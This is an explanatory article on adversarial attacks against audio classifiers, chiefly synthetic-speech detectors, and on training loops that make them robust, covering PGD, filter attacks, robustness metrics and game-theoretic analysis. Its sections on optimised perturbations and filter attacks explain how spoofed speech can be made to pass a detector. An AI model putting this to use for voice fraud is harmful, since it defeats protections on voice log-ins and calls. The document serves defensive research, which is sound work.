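# Training audio classifiers against the strongest of several attacks, and how robustness to one attack can cost robustness to another

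## What is an attack on an audio classifier, and how is robustness measured?

An audio classifier is a program that assigns a sound clip to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spoken words or musical instruments. Much of the research on attacking and defending them concerns synthetic-speech detectors, which label clips as bona fide (genuine human speech) or spoof (speech that a machine generated, or converted from one person's voice into another's). Companies use these detectors to protect voice log-ins, verify recordings and catch telephone fraud.

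A perturbation is any change to a clip that leaves its correct label the same. For example, adding traffic noise to a spoofed clip is a perturbation because the clip is still a spoof. An attack is a perturbation used to make a classifier err, or the method that produces the perturbation. The standard defence is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked clips with their correct labels. This helps against the attack used in training, but the classifier can stay weak against other attacks or become weaker against them.

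In robustness research, an attack alters an existing clip, but in ASVspoof, a long-running series of public challenges for synthetic-speech detectors, the word mostly means a method for generating fake speech. "Spoofing method" is a clearer term for that. The latest evaluation set, described in *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), has 16 attacks, of which only seven are adversarial, meaning designed to manipulate a detector or a speaker-verification system.

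### From a clip to a decision

A computer receives a recording as a waveform, a list of numbers that each give the strength of the signal at one instant, commonly with 16,000 numbers for each second of speech. Some detectors take this list directly. Others first convert it into a spectrogram using the short-time Fourier transform, which slides a short window along the waveform and measures how strong each frequency is inside the window. The spectrogram is a grid with frequency bands along one side and time frames along the other, so network designs from image recognition work on it with little change.

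The network computes a score from either kind of input. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) describes a detector that turns a waveform $v$ into two numbers (logits), one for each class. The bona fide logit serves as the score $s(v)$, and the clip passes as bona fide if $s(v) \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is a preset threshold. An attacker starts with a spoof $v_s$ that the detector catches, so $s(v_s) < \tau$, and looks for a small perturbation $\delta$ such that $s(v_s + \delta) \ge \tau$. The attack takes little effort because it needs no new fake speech.

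The detector can reject a genuine speaker, which the ASVspoof organisers call a miss, or accept a spoof, which they call a false alarm. Some papers reverse these names. Kayhan and Yan treat the spoof as the thing to detect, so for them an accepted spoof is a false negative. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate and false alarm rate are equal, and lower is better.

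With a finite set of clips, both error rates change in steps, so there may be no threshold at which they are exactly equal. *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), the evaluation plan of an earlier challenge, notes this in a footnote. *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025) takes the threshold where the two rates are closest and averages them. If the rates are closest when 4 of 100 genuine clips are rejected and 6 of 100 spoofs are accepted, the EER is 5%.

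Random scores give an EER of about 50%, and a higher EER means that spoofs tend to score above real speech. In Kayhan and Yan's tests, AASIST, a widely used detector that works on raw waveforms, had an EER of 1.17% on clean clips and 61.92% under one optimised attack.

Accuracy can mislead when one class is much larger than the other. *SZU-AFS Antispoofing System for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024) lists a baseline detector with 77.25% accuracy and an EER of 42.70% on the challenge's development set. That set holds 31,334 bona fide clips and 109,616 spoofs, so labeling every clip a spoof would give an accuracy of about 77.8%.

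The EER can be misleading under attack. Wang and colleagues point out that a working detector needs its threshold set in advance, and that the two errors are rarely equally serious. Their challenge now ranks entries by a weighted sum of the two error rates, in which the miss rate counts about 1.9 times as much as the false alarm rate. For another detector, RawGAT-ST, Kayhan and Yan report that one optimised attack succeeded on 97.9% of spoofs, yet the EER under the same attack was only 20.70%. Both figures can be right because the evaluator picks a new threshold for the EER after seeing the attacked scores, while a detector in use keeps the old one.

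### Kinds of attack, and what the attacker knows

Uddin, Farooq and Malik (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, divide attacks into "statistical" and "optimisation-based". Statistical attacks are ordinary audio processing, so "signal-processing attacks" is a plainer name. Li, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption*, test 18 such transformations, which add noise or music, modify the clip (for example, by pitch shift, echo, filtering or changes of speed), or compress it, including with neural-network codecs. None of these requires any calculation on the classifier. Many also happen to clips that nobody is attacking, on a phone line or during an upload, so whether one counts as an attack depends on the intent behind it.

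An optimised attack is a perturbation that the attacker computes against a particular model, usually from its gradients. A gradient lists, for each number in the clip, how fast the model's error would rise if that number increased slightly. Neural-network software already calculates gradients for training, so an attacker who has the model can get them with little extra work.

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture and weights, while an attacker with black-box access sees only its outputs. The testing tool in *Proteus* (2026) uses black-box access. It sends altered clips to a detector through its public interface and uses the outputs to judge chains of transformations. In a transfer attack, a black-box attacker computes an optimised attack on a substitute model and tries it on the real target. Transfer attacks are usually weaker than white-box attacks. In *Towards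 Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an image classifier on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier kept 64% accuracy under black-box transfer attacks and 46% under their strongest white-box attack.

Researchers mostly test defences under white-box access, on the old security principle that a system should stay safe even if the attacker knows how it works. Kayhan and Yan add that a defence that withstands white-box attacks also protects against attackers who know less. That is true if the white-box attack is perfect, but real ones can fail because the gradients have become uninformative, and an attack that uses no gradients may then do better.

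### Projected gradient descent

The best-known optimised attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It relies on the loss, a number that is large when the model's output is far from the correct label. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. PGD leaves the weights alone and adjusts the clip to raise it:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the clip, and move every sample a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
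2. If the total change now exceeds the size limit, pull it back to the nearest change that the limit allows.
3. Repeat from the new clip, where the gradient is different.

For a limit of $\epsilon$ on each sample, one round of this is

$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y))\big)$$

where $x$ is the clip, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights, $L$ the loss and $\alpha$ the step. Suppose the limit is 5 units and the step is 2. A sample whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by 2, then 4, then stops at 5. With a single step the method has its own name, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

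PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation within the limit, because the loss has many separate peaks and PGD climbs to a nearby one. Mądry and colleagues checked how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it found were far apart but had almost the same height, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient methods would not find much worse perturbations for those images, though a search without gradients might. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which produced RawGAT-ST's 97.9%, instead looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, with no fixed limit.

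### How large is a perturbation?

The two most common limits on the size of a perturbation in the literature use the L-infinity norm and the L2 norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single sample, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A perturbation that changes three samples by 3, −4 and 0 has an L-infinity norm of 4 and an L2 norm of 5. An L-infinity limit lets the attacker change every sample slightly, while an L2 limit restricts the total change, which the attacker may spread over the clip or concentrate in one place. Changing every sample by $\epsilon$ gives an L-infinity norm of $\epsilon$ for a clip of any length, but the L2 norm grows with length, from about $126\epsilon$ for a one-second clip sampled at 16 kHz to twice that for a four-second clip.

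Neither takes account of how loud the clip is. Audio engineers use the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\|x\|}{\|d\|}$$

with L2 norms, where $x$ is the clip and $d$ the perturbation. At 20 dB the logarithm equals 1, so the clip's norm is ten times the perturbation's, or the other way about, the perturbation has a tenth of the clip's norm. At 40 dB it has a hundredth. Lu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Audio Classifiers*, argue that this is the more natural measure for sound, and show that a given SNR corresponds to an L2 limit. Rearranging the formula gives the limit, $\|d\| = \|x\| \cdot 10^{-\mathrm{SNR}/20}$, so PGD can run at a chosen SNR by setting a separate L2 cap for each clip.

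SNR is only a rough guide to what a listener notices. Li and colleagues scored their clips with ViSQOL, a program that predicts human ratings of audio quality from 1 to 5, and treated scores above 3 as acceptable. Clips with background music at 5 dB, where the music has more than half the norm of the speech, scored above 3, but clips with Gaussian noise at the same SNR did not.

For pitch shift, echo and compression, these measures are a poor guide to how much a listener hears change. The difference between a steady tone and a pitch-shifted copy has about 1.4 times the norm of the tone itself, because the two waves drift in and out of step. That is an SNR of −3 dB, so the "noise" is louder than the signal, though a listener hears only a slightly higher note. Playing a 200-hertz tone 2.5 milliseconds late turns every peak into a trough and gives an SNR of −6 dB, though nobody would notice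 the delay. The norm of an echo depends on how loud the repeated sound is and hardly at all on how late it comes. A codec's errors depend on the clip, and many of them fall where the ear is least sensitive. Changing the speed alters the number of samples, so the original can't be subtracted sample by sample. A classifier can therefore withstand every perturbation inside a small L2 or L-infinity limit and still be untested against pitch shift, since almost no pitch shifts lie inside that limit.

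Researchers therefore limit each transformation in its own unit, such as semitones, seconds of delay or bitrate. Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues do this for an optimised attack in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*. They use PGD to optimise a filter, which multiplies each frequency band of the spectrogram by a constant, whereas noise is added to it. They keep each constant between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. There is no way to convert between the units used for different attacks, such as semitones and decibels of noise, so any claim that one type of attack is stronger than another depends on the limits chosen for each.

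A common measure for different attacks has to be based on what the clip is for. Li and colleagues mostly keep to transformations with a ViSQOL score of at least 3. The tool in *Proteus* discards chains that damage intelligibility or the speaker's identity too much. The same constraint applies to optimised attacks. In the white-box tests of *MixedTruth* (2026), which studies the detection of synthetic voices and synthetic backgrounds in mixed audio, larger PGD budgets steadily degraded the clips' content and signal quality.

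### Accuracy under several attacks

With one attack, robustness is accuracy on attacked clips. With several attacks, there are four figures to distinguish. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unattacked clips. Mean accuracy is the average of the accuracies under each attack, and worst-attack accuracy is the lowest of them. Union accuracy is the share of clips that the classifier gets right under every attack in the set.

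Take 100 clips, all of which the classifier labels correctly when left alone, and three attacks that each break 10 of them.

| | All three break the same 10 clips | Each breaks a different 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 100 | 100 |
| Mean accuracy | 90 | 90 |
| Worst-attack accuracy | 90 | 90 |
| Union accuracy | 90 | 70 |

Union accuracy is the relevant measure against an attacker who can choose a different attack for each clip. It is never higher than worst-attack accuracy. Testers can't calculate it from the accuracy under each attack alone, so they have to record which clips failed under which attack.

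*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) reports a CIFAR10 image classifier with 81.0% clean accuracy, 44.9% under L-infinity attacks, 61.7% under L2 attacks and 39.4% under L1 attacks (which limit the sum of the absolute changes). Its mean accuracy across the three attacks is 48.7%, its worst-attack accuracy is 39.4% and its union accuracy is 34.9%. Papers use different names for these measures. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) defines a "max" error rate, in which the adversary picks the worst perturbation for each input. This error rate is 100% minus the union accuracy.

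Averages also hide differences between spoofing methods in detector results. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports a pooled EER of 3.60% on the ASVspoof 5 data, but the EERs for single spoofing methods range from 0.48% to 7.74%. An EER is computed from a whole set of scores, so it has no direct union version. Kayhan and Yan report one EER per attack, from which a reader can take the highest. A closer match to union accuracy would give each spoof the highest score achieved by any attack and compute a single EER from those scores.

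### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as two nested problems, $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\,[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)]$. The inner problem is to find the perturbation in an allowed set $S$ that raises the loss most on a training example, which PGD solves approximately. The outer problem is to adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed examples. In practice, training alternates between the two. Each step attacks a batch of training clips using the current weights, then updates the weights on the attacked clips with their correct labels. The next batch needs a new attack because the old perturbations were computed for the old weights. If the loss became small for every perturbation in $S$, no attack from $S$ could succeed, but this guarantee does not cover perturbations outside $S$. Dettmer and colleagues, who trained audio classifiers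 against their filter attack, found that training took up to ten times as long on their larger datasets, and that the classifiers became more robust to strong filters but lost a little clean accuracy.

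## How does a loop of attacking, retraining and re-testing work?

Adversarial training protects a classifier only against the perturbations in its training set, so the natural next step is to train on several attacks. The trainer then has to decide what counts as strongest, because the attack that does the most damage on average may not do the most damage to a particular clip.

### The objective with several attacks

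Call the attacks $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and write $a_i(x)$ for clip $x$ after attack $i$. For MP3 compression, $a_i(x)$ is the same whatever the classifier. For an optimised attack it also depends on the weights $\theta$. If the attacker can use a different attack on each clip, the trainer wants the weights that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i}\ L(\theta, a_i(x), y)\Big]$$

This is the min-max problem of ordinary adversarial training, with a choice of attack added to the inner part. If the attacker has to pick one type of attack and use it on every clip, the maximum moves outside the average:

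$$\min_\theta\ \max_i\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, a_i(x), y)\big]$$

The per-clip objective corresponds to union accuracy and the per-type objective to worst-attack accuracy, and the two objectives can lead to different training. In an invented example, clip A has a loss of 4 under noise and 1 under pitch shift, and clip B has a loss of 1 under noise and 3 under pitch shift. Noise has the higher average loss (2.5 against 2), so a trainer following the per-type objective trains on both clips with noise and leaves clip B's failure under pitch shift unaddressed for now. A trainer following the per-clip objective uses noise for clip A and pitch shift for clip B.

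The per-clip objective suits an attacker who can query the detector freely and try every attack on every clip. The per-type objective suits a phone network that puts the same codec on every call. It also suits Malafide, an attack on speech detectors in which the attacker learns one filter from a sample of spoofs and applies it to all the others. *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters* (Alavi, 2026) studies this attack.

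### Training on the worst attack or on all of them

Tramèr and Boneh describe two strategies for training against several attacks. Both run every attack on each training example. The "max" strategy then trains only on the version with the highest loss, which follows the per-clip objective. The "avg" strategy trains on all the versions with equal weight. This lowers the mean error across attacks, but it can leave the classifier weak against one attack if that helps enough with the others.

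The weights can be updated using only the worst version of a clip, even though the update may change which version is worst. Maini and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, a classical result that the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. A small step computed on the worst perturbation is therefore a correct step for the whole min-max problem. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because it needs the true worst perturbation and PGD finds only an approximate one, but adversarial training still works fairly well.

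Both strategies take about $m$ times as long as training against one optimised attack. Suppose there are three attacks of ten PGD steps each, and each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. With a single attack, a training step takes 10 forward-backward pairs for the attack and 1 for the weight update. "Max" takes 30 pairs for the attacks, three forward passes to compare the losses, and 1 pair for the update. "Avg" takes 30 pairs for the attacks and 3 for the update.

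Because signal-processing attacks need no gradients, the "max" strategy takes less compute than "avg". With three such attacks, "max" needs three forward-only passes and one full pass (forward and backward) per clip, while "avg" needs three full passes. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward one, so "max" takes about twice as long as ordinary training and "avg" about three times as long, not counting the time to run the codecs and filters.

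The choice between "max" and "avg" made little difference in Tramèr and Boneh's image experiments. On CIFAR10, union accuracy under L-infinity and L1 attacks was 61.1% with "max" and 59.4% with "avg". Under L-infinity attacks and small rotations, it was 65.7% with "max" and 65.2% with "avg". Maini and colleagues found that either strategy can produce a model that is very robust to some attacks and weak against others, with results that vary between datasets. They attribute this to running a separate search for each attack without considering the rest of the allowed perturbations, and propose a single search (multi steepest descent) instead.

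### The loop, round by round

Running every attack on every clip is feasible for three attacks but not for a long list. The library in *Proteus* has about 110 variants of audio transformations, which give 1.3 million possible chains of three. A round-based loop avoids this cost by testing the attacks between training runs and training only on those that have done the most damage so far:

```
 1  pool = [no change]
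 2  train the classifier on clean clips
 3  compute each optimised attack against the current weights
 4  measure accuracy on validation clips: clean, and under every attack
 5  repeat
 6      worst = the attack with the lowest accuracy
 7      add worst to the pool (if already there, raise its share)
 8      retrain on clips altered by attacks drawn from the pool
 9      recompute each optimised attack against the new weights
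10      measure accuracy again: clean, and under every attack
11  until worst-attack accuracy has gained under 1 point in each of
    the last 2 rounds, or clean accuracy has dropped below a set floor
12  return the round with the best worst-attack accuracy, among
    those whose clean accuracy stayed above the floor
```

When the list of attacks is too long to test in full, the trainer searches it instead of measuring every attack. The thresholds in line 11 are examples, and the trainer can choose others but must fix them in advance. Line 10 must also cover attacks outside the pool, because training on one attack may have weakened the classifier against another.

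Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, use a loop of this kind on images. Their pool starts with only the unchanged image. After each stretch of training, they search for the chain of colour and contrast changes that lowers accuracy most, add it to the pool, and continue training with chains drawn evenly from the pool. They do this 100 times in each of two classification experiments and about 30 times in an experiment on street scenes. The search applies the same chain to every image, so this is the per-type objective.

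They compared the loop with ordinary training and with random augmentation, which can draw any chain from the full set. The table gives each finished model's accuracy under the worst chain that an evolutionary search found for it. CamVid is a dataset of street scenes, and the model labels every pixel in each one.

| Images | Ordinary training | Random augmentation | Loop with evolutionary search |
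|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.2% | 92.7% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR10 | 56.5% | 86.2% | 91.3% |
| CamVid | 31.1% | 81.1% | 82.2% |

Most of the gain came from random augmentation, which needs no search. The loop added about another five points on the two classification sets and one on CamVid. Any loop should therefore be compared with random augmentation, not just with ordinary training, to measure how much the search itself adds.

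*Proteus* describes a loop in use on a commercial audio detector. Engineers at Resemble AI search for chains that change the detector's score a lot, add them to the training data, and retrain. They then repeat the search on the updated detector to check the fixes and look for new weaknesses. The paper gives no figures for the detector after retraining, so it doesn't show how well the loop works.

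Rounds may be unnecessary when there are only a few transformations and they take little compute. *DeePen* (2025), which tests signal-processing attacks on audio detectors, calls retraining on all available modifications at once the "naive approach" and describes it as common in the literature. Rounds are more useful when there are too many transformations to train on them all, or when the attacks change with the classifier.

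### A worked example

These figures are invented. A detector faces three attacks, and noise is the worst at the start.

| Attacks in training | Noise | Pitch shift | MP3 | Worst-attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 70 | 85 | 60 |
| Noise | 88 | 66 | 84 | 66 |
| Noise, then pitch shift alone | 71 | 90 | 83 | 71 |
| Noise, then noise and pitch shift | 86 | 87 | 83 | 83 |

Training on noise raises accuracy under noise by 28 points but worst-attack accuracy by only 6, so testing on noise alone would overstate the gain in robustness. The strongest attack is now pitch shift, which was already the second strongest, and accuracy under it has fallen from 70% to 66%.

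The next round trains on pitch shift. If the trainer drops noise from the pool, accuracy under noise falls back from 88 to 71, making noise the worst attack again. The following round would then train on noise, and the loop could alternate between the two for a long time. If the trainer keeps both, worst-attack accuracy rises to 83, and the worst attack is now MP3, which neither round trained on. With both in the pool, accuracy is 2 points below its best figure under noise and 3 points below its best under pitch shift.

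Union accuracy could be as low as 56%, because the attacks in the last row break 14, 13 and 17 of every 100 clips and may each break different ones.

### Choices inside the loop

Each round of retraining can keep earlier attacks or drop them, and the clearest measurements of dropping them come from outside audio. In *Continual Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (CARL) of False Data Injection detection*, Aslami, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to spot tampering in a simulated power grid. They then alternated between training a new attacker against the latest detector and retraining the detector on that attacker alone. The detector's accuracy on the original attack fell from 71.6% to 23.6% after one round and to 13.6% after four, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

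Keeping old attacks in the training data prevents a detector from forgetting them, but new attacks still have to be computed. When Aslami and colleagues trained one detector on the original attack and all four learned attackers, it scored 75.4% on the original and at least 98.8% on the others. They warn that the learned attackers had little variety, so much of the test data had already appeared in training. A new attacker, trained against the five earlier detectors but not this one, cut this detector's accuracy to 21.7%.

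Each round can either retrain the classifier from scratch or fine-tune it from the previous weights. Retraining on the whole pool gives every attack a fair share of the training, but requires a full training run each round. Fine-tuning takes much less computation. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) gave image classifiers 100 epochs (passes through the training data) of initial training and only 10 for each new attack. They found that simple fine-tuning on a new attack weakens a classifier against earlier ones, and they reduced this effect by penalising large changes in the logits under attack. Starting from the old weights didn't prevent forgetting in the power-grid experiments either.

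Volpi and Murino also continued training from the previous weights. They noticed that training was easier when they added new transformations while the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, was still high. On CIFAR10, they lowered the rate only after the search had found enough chains.

If the pool includes "no change" and the trainer draws from it evenly, the share of clean clips shrinks every round. In Volpi and Murino's digit experiments, it fell from 100% in the first stretch of training to 1% in the last, and averaged about 5% over the whole run. Clean accuracy still stayed at 99.3%, though digits are an easy task. Alavi fixed the share at half by training on each clip once unchanged and once filtered, and clean error still rose. It is safest to set the share explicitly and check clean accuracy in every round.

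The trainer also has to attack both genuine and spoofed speech. If only spoofs carried added noise in training, the detector could learn to treat noise as a sign of spoofing and reject genuine callers on noisy lines. *Proteus* applies its chains to both classes. Alavi trains half of the filters to make spoofs look genuine and half to make genuine speech look spoofed, but applies all of them to both classes, so the detector can't infer the label from the filter.

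Always picking the worst attack is simple, but when two attacks have results as close as 70.1% and 70.3%, sampling error alone may determine which one enters the pool. Dai and colleagues test a weighted sampling rule, adapted from earlier work by Croce and Hein, that draws one attack per batch with a probability proportional to its recent average loss. In the worked example, the starting detector's error rates are 40% for noise, 30% for pitch shift and 15% for MP3. Using these rates in place of losses, the rule gives noise 47% of the batches, pitch shift 35% and MP3 18%. Every attack stays in training, and each batch takes no more computation than it would with a single attack.

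Alavi's experiments suggest that the choice of when to stop and which round to keep can matter more than the attacks themselves. The usual rule in those experiments was to keep the epoch with the lowest EER on validation speech from the same spoofing methods as the training data. A second rule also counted clean and attacked speech from spoofing methods outside the training data. This led to much earlier epochs, 1.6 on average instead of 7.1. On a further set of unseen spoofing methods, it lowered the EER under filter attack by 9.9 points and the clean EER by 5.4 points.

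With the second rule, a standard detector reached an EER of 18.3% under the filter attack, compared with 19.5% for one trained on worst-case filters, and the standard detector's clean EER was half as high. The study used only three training runs per setting, so the small gap under attack is weak evidence that either detector is more robust. The stopping rule had a large effect, so anyone comparing a loop with a baseline should choose the stopping point for both in the same way.

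### The loop as a game

Game theorists would describe this loop as a two-player zero-sum game. The trainer chooses a classifier, the attacker chooses an attack, and the classifier's loss is the attacker's gain. Either player may use a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

In the worked example, the detector trained on noise has a worst-attack accuracy of 66, and the one trained next on pitch shift alone has 71. Choosing between them at random for each clip, with a 46% chance of using the noise detector and a 54% chance of using the pitch-shift detector, would give an accuracy of about 79 under either attack. The attacker's best mixture, 59% noise and 41% pitch shift, also limits the trainer to 79.

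The double oracle algorithm builds such a game step by step. *DO-GAN* (2021) describes how it solves a small game for its equilibrium, adds each player's best response to the other's mixture, and repeats until neither response improves on the equilibrium. In the example, the trainer would respond with a detector trained on 59% noise and 41% pitch shift. If that detector performed like the one in the table's last row, it would score about 86 against the mixture and so be added to the game. The attacker's best response to it would be MP3.

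The round-based loop is a simplified version of this. It keeps a pool of attacks but only the latest classifier, and it usually draws from the pool evenly instead of computing the equilibrium mixture.

If both players have finitely many options, double oracle must finish, because every step before the last adds at least one new option. But it may have to add all of them, and *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) shows that the number of steps can be exponential. This guarantee is of little practical use for neural networks, whose possible weight settings are finite in number only because computers store numbers with limited precision.

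A more useful guarantee comes from multiplicative weights, a method that gives more training to whichever attacks have done the most damage so far. Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, apply it to a fixed list of $m$ corruptions. Let $L_i(\theta)$ be the average loss under corruption $i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In round $t$ the trainer gives corruption $i$ a weight

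$$w_t[i] \propto \exp\Big(\eta \sum_{s<t} L_i(\theta_s)\Big)$$

where $\eta$ sets how quickly the weights react, and trains a classifier $\theta_t$ on corruptions mixed in those proportions. Let $\tau$ be the lowest worst-case loss that any single classifier could achieve, and suppose that training always gets within a factor $\alpha$ of the best possible loss on a given mixture. After $T$ rounds, choosing at random among the $T$ classifiers gives an expected loss, under every corruption on the list, of at most

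$$\alpha\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2\log m}{T}}$$

The proof starts from the classifier that achieves $\tau$, which has a loss of at most $\tau$ under every corruption and so under any mixture of them. Each trained classifier therefore has a loss of at most $\alpha\tau$ on its own mixture. The weighting rule ensures that, over all the rounds, the mixtures did almost as much damage as the single worst corruption would have done, falling short by at most the square-root term.

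With three corruptions and 100 rounds, the square root is about 0.15, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 880 rounds. The number of corruptions matters much less, since a thousand corruptions need only about six times as many rounds as three.

This guarantee covers a random choice among the $T$ classifiers. If the losses are convex in the weights (the loss at the average of two weight settings is never above the average of their losses), the trainer can average the weights of all $T$ into a single classifier with the same guarantee. Linear models with standard losses meet this condition, but neural networks don't, and averaging the weights of two good networks may produce a useless one.

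Chen and colleagues prove that finding a single robust solution is NP-hard in general, meaning that no fast method is known and probably none exists. Averaging the networks' predictions keeps the guarantee, because common training losses are convex in the prediction, but every network then has to run on every clip. The guarantee also depends on training getting within a known factor of the best possible result, which nobody can promise for a deep network.

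One test on MNIST digits used four sets of four corruptions. Reweighting the corruptions gave a much lower worst-case loss than training on each one alone, alternating between them, or mixing them equally. After 50 rounds, the averaged predictions of the 50 networks had a worst-case loss of 0.19 to 0.34, while a single network picked at random from them had a loss of 1.25 to 1.31. A team that deploys only the last network from its loop will probably get a loss closer to the higher range.

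### Why the loop can go round in circles

The guarantee is weaker still for optimised attacks, because their perturbations depend on the model's weights and so don't form a fixed list. If the trainer stores perturbations computed against the old weights, every round adds new ones and the list never ends. The trainer could instead treat "the worst perturbation within the limit" as one entry on the list, but training would then have to come close to the lowest possible loss against perturbations that change with every update.

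Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove that alternating between the best attack and the best classifier can fail to settle even for a linear classifier. Suppose that one feature averages +1 in class 1 and −1 in class 2, and that the attacker can shift it by 2:

1. The classifier gives the feature a positive weight, since high values suggest class 1.
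2. The attacker shifts class 1 down by 2 and class 2 up by 2, so their averages swap to −1 and +1.
3. The trainer fits a new classifier to the attacked data, and the weight turns negative.
4. The best attack now pushes the other way, which moves the averages to +3 and −3.
5. Retraining makes the weight positive again, and the cycle restarts.

The feature is useless against this attacker, so its weight should be zero. Balcan and colleagues prove that there is an equilibrium in which every such feature has zero weight. In that equilibrium, the attacker shifts each class by only 1, which makes both classes average zero, so the feature carries no information. The alternating procedure doesn't reach this equilibrium because it always uses the attack that does the most damage to the latest classifier.

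Pooling both shifts can help if the proportions are right. If three quarters of the examples have the swapping shift and one quarter have the opposite shift, the feature's average for class 1 is $0.75 \times (-1) + 0.25 \times 3 = 0$. With an even split the average is +1, so the classifier would keep using the feature.

In an artificial dataset with 2,000 such features and one robust feature that was right 70% of the time, the alternating procedure produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack. Putting the formula for the worst perturbation directly into the training loss, which is possible for linear models, gave about 70% on both. When the task was to tell zeros from ones in MNIST, the two methods were about equally robust if the trainer made one weight update per attack. Making more updates per attack means training longer on perturbations computed for old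 weights, which made the alternating procedure less robust. It lost about 10 points of accuracy under attack with two updates and almost 20 with three.

The power-grid experiments show a similar lack of progress in a neural network. Each time Aslami and colleagues retrained the detector on the latest attacker, they then trained a new attacker that cut the detector's accuracy to below 10%. The attacks worked as well in the fourth round as in the first, and the attackers' behaviour hardly changed between rounds.

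Storing the method of attack in the pool and recomputing the perturbations for every batch, as ordinary adversarial training does, is therefore safer for a loop that includes optimised attacks. Alavi found a way to do nearly this for speech detectors with little extra training time. The method keeps eight filters and adjusts them alongside the detector, using gradients that the weight update already requires, so the filters adapt as the detector changes. Each filter also has a small chance of being reset at every step, which stops all eight from becoming alike. An epoch took 6.9 minutes, compared with 6.7 for random filters.

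## How is the strongest audio attack found, and how should the retrained classifier be re-tested?

A training loop can train only on the attacks its search finds. If the search misses a strong attack, the classifier stays weak against it, and the measured worst-attack accuracy is higher than the true one. Researchers search for audio attacks by following gradients, by trying chains of ordinary transformations, or by drawing transformations at random.

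### Following gradients to a filter

PGD can search for any perturbation whose settings have gradients, as long as the attacker can pull the settings back inside a limit. In the filter attack of Dettmer and colleagues, the settings are the constants $h_i$ that multiply the spectrogram's frequency bands. One step of the search is

$$h_i \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon]}\Big(h_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\sum_j g_{i,j}\Big)$$

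where $g_{i,j}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the filtered spectrogram at band $i$ and frame $j$. Every constant starts at 1, which leaves the clip unchanged. The sum over frames estimates whether a higher value in that band would raise the loss on balance, and the constant moves by $\alpha$ in that direction. The search stops when the classifier makes a mistake or the steps run out.

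By the chain rule, the exact gradient for $h_i$ is $\sum_j x_{i,j}\,g_{i,j}$, where $x$ is the unfiltered spectrogram. The published formula leaves out $x_{i,j}$, so it weights every frame equally and may change $h_i$ in the wrong direction for some bands.

Dettmer and colleagues attacked two classifiers, PaSST (a transformer) and CNN14 (a convolutional network). They trained five copies of each classifier on each of three datasets: ESC-50 (50 classes of environmental sound), SpeechCommands (35 spoken words), and NSynth (notes from musical instruments). The filter has only 128 constants for PaSST and 64 for CNN14, but it lowered accuracy substantially on all three datasets, even with small $\epsilon$.

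PGD did significantly more damage than random search, which draws filters at random within the same limit, in five of the six combinations of classifier and dataset. The exception was CNN14 on NSynth. The paper doesn't report how many filters each method tried, so it is hard to tell how much of PGD's advantage comes from using gradients.

Neither method reliably found the strongest filter at $\epsilon = 1$, the one case where the answer is known. There the limit allows every constant to be zero, which blanks the spectrogram, so the classifier gives the same answer for every clip. Because the attack can miss the strongest filter, the true worst-case accuracy can be lower than the accuracy measured under the attack. The limit is also too loose at $\epsilon = 1$, because a blank clip no longer has a correct label.

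For adversarial training, they trained one PaSST model on each dataset at each of ten values of $\epsilon$, from 0.1 to 1. Training improved robustness on all three datasets, even at small $\epsilon$, but accuracy still fell when the test $\epsilon$ was larger than the training $\epsilon$. ESC-50, with only 1,200 training clips, remained the easiest to attack. Because they trained only one model per setting, they couldn't estimate how much the results vary between training runs. They tested the trained models only against the same filter attack, so the results don't show how the training affected robustness to noise or pitch shift.

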